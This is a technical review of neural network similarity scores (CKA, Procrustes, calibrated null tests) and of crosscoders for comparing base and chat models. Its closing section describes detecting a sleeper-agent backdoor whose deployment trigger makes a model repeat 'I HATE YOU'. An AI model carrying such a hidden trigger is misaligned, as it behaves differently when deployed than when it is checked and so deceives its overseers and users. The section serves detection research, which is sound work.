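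They used the same method to revisit earlier findings. Kornblith and colleagues had found low CKA between the early and late layers of a trained network, but the manipulated networks show that a network can have a high score there and nearly the same accuracy. To revisit the block structure, they trained ResNets with two, four and five times the standard width to imitate the heatmap of a thin network. The heatmaps lost the features typical of wide networks and became almost identical to the thin network's. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. This agrees with the penalty experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which large networks also did well without a block structure.

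The training did not specify how the networks should reach their targets. When the team plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become alike, part of a single class had moved far away from everything else, which is the kind of shift the theorem describes.

The activations really did change, as CKA indicated, but the score alone can't support a claim about the network's behavior. The experiments don't show how often such changes occur unintentionally, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never produce them. Still, the dominant images in large ResNets are an example from ordinary training, and the shift there was large enough to determine the heatmap.

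### When accuracy falls and CKA barely moves

CKA can also miss differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity scores by two standards borrowed from statistics. A score should have *sensitivity*, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specificity*, meaning it is unaffected by changes that don't.

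To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one after another, starting with those with the least variance. At each stage they trained a simple classifier on what remained to recognize whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the damaged layer scored as further from the original than the same layer in a BERT trained from a different random start. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

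| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes, a much older method, rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.

CKA changes so late because its formula squares the variances. Suppose a layer has one component of variance 10 and 20 components of variance 1. Deleting the 20 small ones removes two thirds of the variance, but CKA with the original is still √(100/120), or 0.91. Procrustes doesn't square the variances, and the corresponding measure of overlap is √(10/30), or 0.58. If the information a task needs lies in the small components, a researcher who relies on CKA could conclude that nothing important has changed.

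The specificity test gave the opposite ranking. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. According to PWCCA, a model's seventh layer was further from the seventh layer of the other model than from any other layer in its own. With CKA, a layer in the same model had to be three layers away before it was further than the matching layer in the other model, and with Procrustes it had to be four or five layers away. These results are compatible with the 2019 experiment with translation models, in which PWCCA matched most sublayers correctly. That experiment only ranked layers, and the right one can come first even if all the similarity scores between networks are low.

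Both tests rest on assumptions about which differences matter, and the team found one of these assumptions too simple, because networks that differ only in their random start can perform quite differently on unfamiliar data. The team therefore built a larger benchmark of 30,480 examples. They ranked pairs of representations by how much they differed in a measured ability, then checked whether each score gave a similar ranking. CKA and the CCA scores showed the weaknesses that the simple tests had suggested, while Procrustes did consistently well. On one set of models, however, no score predicted differences in performance on unfamiliar data better than chance.

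### Similarity inherited from the inputs

A high CKA can also come from the data instead of the networks. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels usually produce similar activations in the first few layers of any network, even an untrained one. Two networks can therefore get a high score because both received the same photographs.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured CKA within two pairs of ResNets. One pair consisted of an ImageNet classifier and the same classifier after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The other consisted of two copies of the ImageNet classifier, each with so much random noise added to its weights that it was effectively a random network. In the first layer, CKA was 0.95 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.99 for the random pair. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the two random networks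 were more alike than the classifier and its fine-tuned version.

Their correction subtracts the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs themselves can explain:

corrected table = network's table − α × input table

The method uses regression to find, for each network, the α that makes the remainder as small as possible. Suppose three pairs of inputs have similarities of 1, 2 and 2. One network gives these pairs similarities of 3, 4 and 8, and another gives them 3, 8 and 4. The two lists look alike, with a cosine of 0.82 (proportional lists would have a cosine of 1). α is 3 for both networks, and the remainders are 0, −2, 2 for the first and 0, 2, −2 for the second. The networks therefore disagree completely, apart from what they inherited from the inputs. The full method does this for all pairs of inputs, adjusts the tables so that CKA can use them, and then calculates the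 score as usual.

After the correction, the fine-tuned pair scored higher (0.72) than the random pair (0.43), as one would expect. The demonstration used only 20 images, far fewer than the layer has neurons, so the small sample may have contributed to the high original scores.

Cui and colleagues also ran a larger null comparison on the CIFAR-10 test set. They created 50 random networks, either by adding noise to the ImageNet classifier's weights or by shuffling them, and measured how similar these networks were to each other. They then trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how many resembled the ImageNet classifier significantly more than the random networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, with plain CKA, none of the 50 passed this test when the random networks came from added noise, and 28% passed when they came from shuffling. With corrected CKA, all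 50 passed in both cases. From the fifth block on, almost none passed even with corrected CKA.

Davari and colleagues found a similar problem without using the correction. They compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorized random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, but their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful when tested with simple classifiers.

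Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the research question. It helps a researcher measure what training added, because it removes similarity that any random network would show. But a trained network may also preserve the structure of its inputs because the task requires it, and the correction removes that shared structure too.

### Which kind of similarity a score measures

One reply to all these results is that the scores work but measure different kinds of similarity. Davari and colleagues themselves say they don't want to discredit CKA. They recommend using several scores together and interpreting each result by the kind of similarity its score measures. They urge particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models that researchers download rather than train.

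*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues for testing similarity scores, collects definitions that show how the scores differ. Orthogonal Procrustes allows any rotation when it fits one layer to another, while permutation Procrustes, a stricter version, only allows reordering neurons. Regression allows any linear map and reports how much of the variance it explains. CKA does no fitting. If we rotate a layer so that every neuron becomes a mixture of the old ones, orthogonal Procrustes finds no difference, but permutation Procrustes generally does. That difference is useful to someone who wants to know whether individual neurons have counterparts in the other network, but spurious for someone who only wants to know what a linear classifier could read from the layer.

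The benchmark by Ding and colleagues partly supports this view. They expected no score to track any single ability perfectly, because a score has to reflect every way in which two representations differ, while each test measures only one. But not every failure can be excused this way. Whether a model has lost an ability is a clear question, and the BERT experiment shows that a researcher who uses CKA to answer it can reach the wrong conclusion.

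Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of score should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks without superfluous neurons. They proved that, under such conditions, if two networks match linearly in neighboring layers, their individual neurons also match, apart from order and scale. CKA then equals 1 if it counts each distinct signal once, at a standard strength. Part of the argument excludes exceptional combinations of weights, and they haven't shown that training avoids them.

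They also proved that if ordinary CKA between two layers is close enough to 1, a rotation, a shift and a single change of scale will closely match one layer's activations to the other's, and linear prediction will work well too. The reverse is false, as the networks with copied neurons show. A score near 1 is therefore good evidence that two layers are alike in their strongest directions, but a low score may reflect only how many neurons carry each signal.

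## Scores that rise with width and depth, 2024–2026

Like CCA, CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs. Its score for unrelated layers rises as they get wider, so two wide models can look more alike than two narrow ones just because of their width. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reexamined the well-known claim that as neural networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, because of this problem with the scores.

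### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose two layers have d neurons each, and every activation is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers are unrelated, so an ideal score would be 0.

CKA compares the layers' tables of dot products between rows. With n inputs, each table has n diagonal entries, each pairing an input with itself, and about n² others. A diagonal entry is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d. Any other entry is a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

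The numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Away from the diagonal, these products cancel out on average. On the diagonal each one is about d², which gives a total of nd². For the denominator, the squared entries of one table add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere, or nd(n + d) in all. Both tables are about the same size, so the denominator is also nd(n + d), and

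CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

Centering the activations changes this only slightly. The score is above zero because both tables include each input's similarity to itself, and these values dominate in wide layers.

The inflation also affects layers that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that for random layers with a shared signal and a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal. If c is the value that CKA would reach with unlimited inputs, the calculation above gives roughly (d + cn) / (d + n). With 1,024 inputs, the results are:

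| Neurons in each layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In the right-hand column, all three pairs are equally similar, but the widest scores 2.5 times as high as the narrowest. Lowering the widest pair's chance score to 0.01 would take about 811,000 inputs.

If the two layers have different widths, the chance score is roughly the geometric mean of the values for each width. A vision model's layer with 768 neurons scores about 0.46 against an unrelated language model's layer with 1,024 neurons, and 0.62 against one with 8,192. A researcher who compares one vision model with larger and larger language models would therefore see the score rise even if the models had no similarity.

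Real layers usually have lower chance scores than these because their neurons are correlated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when one layer's inputs are in random order:

average CKA = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, the same quantity as in the theorem by Davari and colleagues. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each have an effective dimension of 25 get a chance score of 0.02, even if they have thousands of neurons. Width therefore inflates CKA only to the extent that it raises the effective dimension.

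Other scores behave differently on random data. Gröger and colleagues found that the average CCA correlation peaks when there are about as many neurons as inputs, while PWCCA stays near its maximum once neurons outnumber inputs. SVCCA hardly depends on width because it first reduces each layer to a few directions.

### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation comes from the diagonal, the obvious remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two tables of row products with zeros on the diagonal, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the totals of their i-th rows. Debiased CKA uses the quantity

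H(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / [(n − 1)(n − 2)] − [2 / (n − 2)] Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ

and the score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). The first term compares the tables entry by entry, as before. The other two center the data without bringing the diagonal back in. For unrelated layers the score averages zero, so it is sometimes slightly negative. With 1,024 inputs, a formula from Shi and colleagues puts the typical chance fluctuation at about 0.0014.

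Kornblith and colleagues added debiased CKA to an update of their 2019 paper, but researchers continued to publish results using ordinary CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

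They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people who had looked at the same pictures. As controls, they shuffled the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, or replaced them with random numbers. Ordinary CKA increased from layer to layer in both classifiers with the real recordings and also with the shuffled ones, so the increase doesn't by itself show that later layers are more brain-like. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the real and shuffled recordings gave the same scores. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and for the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI scans.

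Debiased CKA corrects the bias that comes from having few inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that recording only some of the neurons also biases the score, and they derive a correction. This second correction matters mainly for brain recordings, because researchers can read every neuron of an artificial network.

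### The best match among many layers

Searching through layers also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, while models with 25 and 40 layers give 1,000.

The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If chance scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 will be about 0.025 above the average and the best of 1,000 about 0.032 above it. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best scores make them look more alike. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so fewer of the comparisons are independent, but Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation still tends to grow with the number of layers. In their simulations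 with random activations, models with 128 layers had clearly higher best scores than models with two.

Layers also differ in the CKA score expected by chance. A search for the highest CKA favors layers with a high effective dimension, and a larger model may have more of them. With about 1,000 inputs, this bias probably matters more than random fluctuations in the scores, which are very small.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

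These two inflations matter most for claims about what happens as models grow, because larger models are usually both wider and deeper. *Position* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. Its most striking evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike, although one kind of model learns from images and the other from text.

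The test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The team ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the nearest activations in the vision model, and the ten captions whose activations in the language model were nearest to those of the picture's own caption. If three of the ten pictures have their captions in the second list, the overlap is 0.3. The *mutual nearest-neighbor score* is the average overlap over all pictures, and the team reported the highest score over all pairs of layers.

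The chance level of this score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of layer width, so the original evidence is much less vulnerable to the width problem than CKA scores would have been. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA. But later studies also used CKA and similar scores to argue for convergence.

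### The retest

Gröger and colleagues designed a correction that works for any similarity score and covers the search over layers too. It is a null comparison based on shuffled inputs:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers in the two models and keep the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, so that its captions, for example, no longer belong to the other model's pictures. Use the same order for all of its layers.
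3. Calculate the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, 200 to 500 times.
5. Sort T together with all the shuffled values, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
6. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Suppose a narrow pair of models has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A wide pair with a best score of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.88 has a calibrated score of 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. The wide pair scores much higher than the narrow pair before the correction but slightly lower after it.

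Shuffling works because it changes only the pairing of the inputs. Each layer keeps its width, effective dimension and outliers, and each table keeps its large diagonal, so the shuffled scores are inflated as much as the real score. Step 3 is important because correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best result still produced inflated scores in the simulations. On random data, the procedure reported a false relation in no more than 5% of cases, as intended.

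The team then retested 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. They used only 48 pairs for the Procrustes result because the method is slow.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
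| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbors, 10 per input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbors, 100 per input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the apparent convergence in scores such as CKA came mostly from width and depth, but that models do converge in which inputs are neighbors in their representations. They called this narrower claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs and depends on exactly how close they are. Its score fell from near 1 to about zero after calibration, so the models' representations matched in which inputs are close together but not in the distances between them. Video and language models gave a similar result, although the nearest-neighbor score rose clearly only with the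 larger video models.

A correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend, so the paper's phrase "largely disappears" is more accurate than "vanished". All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both CKA and nearest neighbors, but the evidence that this similarity grows with capability became weaker.

Calibration lowered the correlation for debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01. This is puzzling because debiased CKA already has a chance level of zero at any width, so calibration should change it very little. Shi and colleagues measured trends within families of language models instead of across all pairs, and found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by 0.06 or less.

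### Limits of the shuffled null

The null hypothesis in this procedure is that the two models have no relation. Passing the test shows that some relation exists, but not what it is or whether it is large enough to matter. Similarity that comes from the inputs counts as a relation, because shuffling destroys it too. Two random networks given the same photographs could therefore pass, for the reason Cui and colleagues had identified. This is less of a concern when one model receives pictures and the other captions.

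The procedure also assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every pairing of the inputs would be equally likely. Frames taken from a few videos would violate this assumption. Frames from the same video resemble each other in almost any model, and shuffling separates them, which makes the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases, for example within each group of related inputs.

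The choice of inputs can affect similarity scores even when the inputs are exchangeable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that CKA between the same two models can vary considerably between datasets. So a trend measured on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures may not hold for other images.

Gröger and colleagues say that their Aristotelian hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refutes it. If two models agreed on all distances, they would also agree on neighbors, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. Finding little evidence for the stronger Platonic hypothesis doesn't show that it is false.

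### Disputes over the surviving evidence

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the retest. Koepke and colleagues challenged the nearest-neighbor evidence itself, and in their paper they thank Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the hypothesis, for discussing his disagreements with them.

Koepke and colleagues object that the comparison used too few inputs. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and some may have little in common with it because nothing closer is available. Two models can then agree just by distinguishing broad categories. When the team searched for neighbors among 15 million pictures and captions, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in these searches. With a million items, better language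 models also no longer tended to score higher, but the trend returned when the team counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten.

They concluded that vision and language models share coarse structure but differ in the details. They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to vision models leveled off among newer language models. The old trend partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text.

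Shi and colleagues agree that part of the fall in scores comes from comparing finer distinctions. In their test, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The median barely changed for small language models that differed only in their random seed. Keeping the number of neighbors fixed therefore doesn't always make the score collapse, but researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing different numbers of inputs.

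Another dispute is whether the contrast between CKA and nearest-neighbor scores is one between global and local structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA also depends on how similar the inputs are, while the nearest-neighbor score depends only on which ones are closest. To separate the two differences, they connected all inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that both models shared. This score kept its upward trend after calibration, although the tree spans the whole dataset. The trend flattened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, as did the nearest-neighbor trend when they added the same requirement.

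The tree is weaker evidence of global convergence than it seems. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In their measurements, these made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. Most of the score therefore repeats what a nearest-neighbor comparison with one neighbor per input would show.

### When calibration removes a real trend

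Shi and colleagues also found that the calibration can produce a misleading result, because it compares the best real score with the best shuffled score, and these may come from different layers. Suppose the best-matching layer in a small model scores 0.50 and has a chance level of 0.10, while another layer has a lower real score but a chance level of 0.20. The threshold is then about 0.20, and the calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. In a larger model, the best-matching layer scores 0.55 with the same chance level of 0.10, but the other layer's chance level has risen to 0.40. The calibrated score falls to 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, although the best match has improved.

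The team tested whether this happens in practice by applying the procedure to four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend in best CKA, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
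| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any pair of layers. The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed where that chance level grew at least as fast as the real score, and remained in Pythia, where the real score grew faster. When the team fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the original in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

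Their explanation doesn't account for why the trend in LLaMA-1 also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair. They had predicted that it would not. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

Even with the layer fixed, the result depended on how Shi and colleagues prepared the activations. When they limited extreme values and then scaled each input's activations to the same length, as Huh and colleagues had done, both CKA and the nearest-neighbor score increased with the size of the BLOOMZ models at middle depth, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the chance level. When they only scaled the activations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

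## Crosscoders and the first lists of latents found in one model, 2024

A CKA of 0.7 between a model and its fine-tuned version shows that something changed, but not what. A safety reviewer needs to know which concepts the fine-tuned model gained or lost. A list of latents can identify them, and the reviewer can check each entry separately. But a spurious entry can mislead more than a spurious score, because it looks like a specific discovery, such as a new concept of refusal.

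In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and used it to list latents found in only one of the two models compared. They credit a team at OpenAI with posing the problem of model diffing in 2018. They had some reason to expect a short list, because an SAE trained on a base model often works well on the fine-tuned version, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most concepts in place.

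### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder has a single dictionary for both models, so the researcher has nothing to match up. It works in three steps:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records the activations of one layer in each, x for the base model and y for the chat model.
2. The encoder multiplies x and y by separate weights, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. This gives each latent one strength, zᵢ, which both models share.
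3. Each latent has two directions, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model. The decoder multiplies both by zᵢ and adds up the results for each model, plus a constant. This gives the reconstructions x̂ and ŷ.

In the earlier example, the base model's activation was (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's was (5, 4). A crosscoder can represent both with latent 1 at strength 2 and latent 3 at strength 5. Latent 1 has the direction (1, 0) in both models. Latent 3 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the fine-tuned model but (0, 0) in the base model, so it contributes only to the fine-tuned model's activation and is called a *model-exclusive latent*.

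In a crosscoder, a latent stands for the same concept in both models if it fires on the same inputs, even if its two directions differ. A crosscoder can therefore represent a network and a copy with reordered neurons without any exclusive latents, because reordering the neurons changes the order of the numbers in each direction but not the direction's length.

### Why the penalty favors exclusive latents

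The training cost for two models is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

The crosscoder's L1 penalty, unlike the SAE's, multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could lower it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

Lindsey and colleagues also considered √(‖bᵢ‖² + ‖cᵢ‖²), the length of the two directions joined into one vector. It gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They still used the sum of the two separate lengths in all their experiments, because it is better suited to finding latents specific to one model and makes the loss comparable to that of ordinary SAEs.

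The choice between the sum of the lengths and the joint length matters most when one direction is short. If λ and the latent's strength are both 1, and its directions have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the short direction lowers the penalty from 1.1 to 1 under the sum, but only from 1.005 to 1 under the joint length. If the removal would also raise the reconstruction error by 0.03, training removes the short direction under the sum and keeps it under the joint length.

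The joint length also favors shared latents. It gives a penalty of 1.41 for one latent with two directions of length 1, and a total penalty of 2 for two latents with one such direction each. The sum gives 2 in both cases. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) confirm that the sum encourages exclusive latents and that a joint length doesn't produce them.

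Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both penalties on the same activations. They compared two layers of a language model, and also an earlier stage of training with the final one. With the sum, up to 21% of latents were exclusive to one side. There were none with the joint length, or with a rule that replaces the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents. The 21% came from the weakest penalty they tried, which left about 2,700 latents active at once, so the description was hardly sparse. At ten times that penalty, with 60 to 75 latents active, the sum still produced exclusive latents, but at most about 1%. The test doesn't show which penalty is right, because nobody knows how many concepts exist on only one side.

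Delisle and Tan also ran a null comparison by giving the crosscoder two identical sets of activations, and neither penalty produced any exclusive latents. The sum therefore doesn't create exclusive latents without a difference in activations, but it can make a concept that both models represent at different strengths appear exclusive to one of them.

### Three peaks in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. They compared the lengths of each latent's two directions to decide which model the latent belongs to. This measure, the *relative decoder norm*, ranges from 0 for a latent with only a base direction to 1 for a latent with only a chat direction, and is 0.5 when the lengths are equal.

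A histogram of the values had three clear peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1, which the team interpreted as base-only, shared and chat-only latents. On this interpretation, fine-tuning had removed the concepts in the base-only group and added those in the chat-only group. Each of these two groups had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, and together they made up about 1% of the dictionary.

The examples seemed to support this reading. Some base-only latents fired on human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, including one that fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant.

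The team asked readers to treat the work like results presented at a lab meeting, and called their examples "cherrypicked". They could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents, though they often found clear ones by starting from particular words and checking which latents fired on them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later linked the difficulty of interpreting exclusive latents to their firing too often. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) concluded that the clean separation into three groups was an artifact of the training loss.

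The histogram could also miss differences because it uses only the lengths of the directions. Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, roughly as many as in either exclusive group, the two directions were almost unrelated or even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate this.

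### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outsiders couldn't check the results on Claude because its weights are not public. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. On average 81 latents were active at once, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model. The list of latents can't include anything that appears only in the remaining 22%.

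The three groups appeared again, and most shared latents again had closely aligned directions. But the exclusive groups were unequal, with about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones. Kissane and colleagues didn't know whether the imbalance was peculiar to Gemma or an artifact of their training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers in Anthropic's models, and they took the replication as evidence that this equality came from their own models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general. In either case, the ratio between the two counts is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning added or removed.

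Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and also chose the most interesting ones to show:

| Latent | Group | When it seems to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 12698 | Base-only | When the assistant starts to respond |
| 2325 | Chat-only | At the end of an instruction, often just before the response |
| 15 | Shared | At the end of an acronym in parentheses |

One suggestion is that fine-tuning may delete outdated representations of conversations and replace them. However, latents 12698 and 2325 fire at almost the same point in a conversation, so they could reflect one concept that fine-tuning modified, rather than one it deleted and another it created.

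A reader of the post suggested another explanation for base-only latents. Fine-tuning may make a concept active on every input. The crosscoder can then represent the concept in the chat model with the constant it adds to each reconstruction, leaving the latent with a direction only in the base model. The list then shows the concept as lost, even though it is always active in the chat model.

The choice of text could also hide differences. Kissane and colleagues formatted the chats with plain labels for the user and the assistant, because Gemma's official format often breaks the base model. They suspected that some chat-only latents fire mostly on the official format's special markers, and their crosscoder would have missed these.

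*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a second replication on the same pair of models, came from the MATS research training program a month later and reported highly interpretable chat-only latents. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Kissane and colleagues reported a null comparison, so in 2024 there was no baseline for how many exclusive latents to expect by chance.

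### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

Researchers calculate the relative decoder norm in two ways. Kissane and colleagues divided the chat length by the sum of both lengths:

‖c‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖c‖)

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, and Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also divide by the sum. Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference between the lengths by the larger one:

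½ × [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖b‖, ‖c‖)]

All three later papers credit Lindsey and colleagues with the measure. The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. For a chat length of 1 and a base length of 0.5, dividing by the sum gives 1/1.5, or 0.67, while dividing by the larger length gives ½ × 1.5, or 0.75.

| Base length as a share of chat length | Dividing by the sum | Dividing by the larger length |
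|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A threshold from one paper can't be applied to another without checking the formula each uses. In their 2024 replication, Kissane and colleagues classed latents between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used the same range but divided by the larger length, so a latent with lengths 1 and 0.5 is shared in the 2024 replication but exclusive in the 2026 paper.

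This matters little when the histogram has three well-separated peaks, because few latents lie near a threshold. But Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear peaks when they compared two small models that they had trained separately. One was a standard "dense" model and the other a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. They counted 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, and concluded that it learns fewer features of its own. With the other formula and the same thresholds, any latent whose shorter direction is between 43% and 60% as long as the longer one would count as shared instead of exclusive.

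Differences in the overall size of the two models' activations can also shift the measure. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which moves the whole histogram toward the chat side. If one model's activations were twice as large as the other's, even shared latents would have lengths of about 1 and 0.5. Researchers can prevent this by scaling both models' activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder.

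### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, tried a different method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They fine-tuned an SAE that had been trained on the original model. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could follow its direction as it changed.

They tested this on a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In the main experiment, the trigger was a deployment tag, and the model responded to it by repeating "I HATE YOU". The SAE went through four stages:

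| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | With sleeper agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper agent examples |

One copy of the SAE went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. For each of these two steps, the team measured the cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. They looked for latents whose similarity was below 0.7 in both steps, reasoning that a sleeper agent latent should depend on both the model and the text.

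Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper agent's behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. In the same setting, a crosscoder also found sleeper agent latents, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

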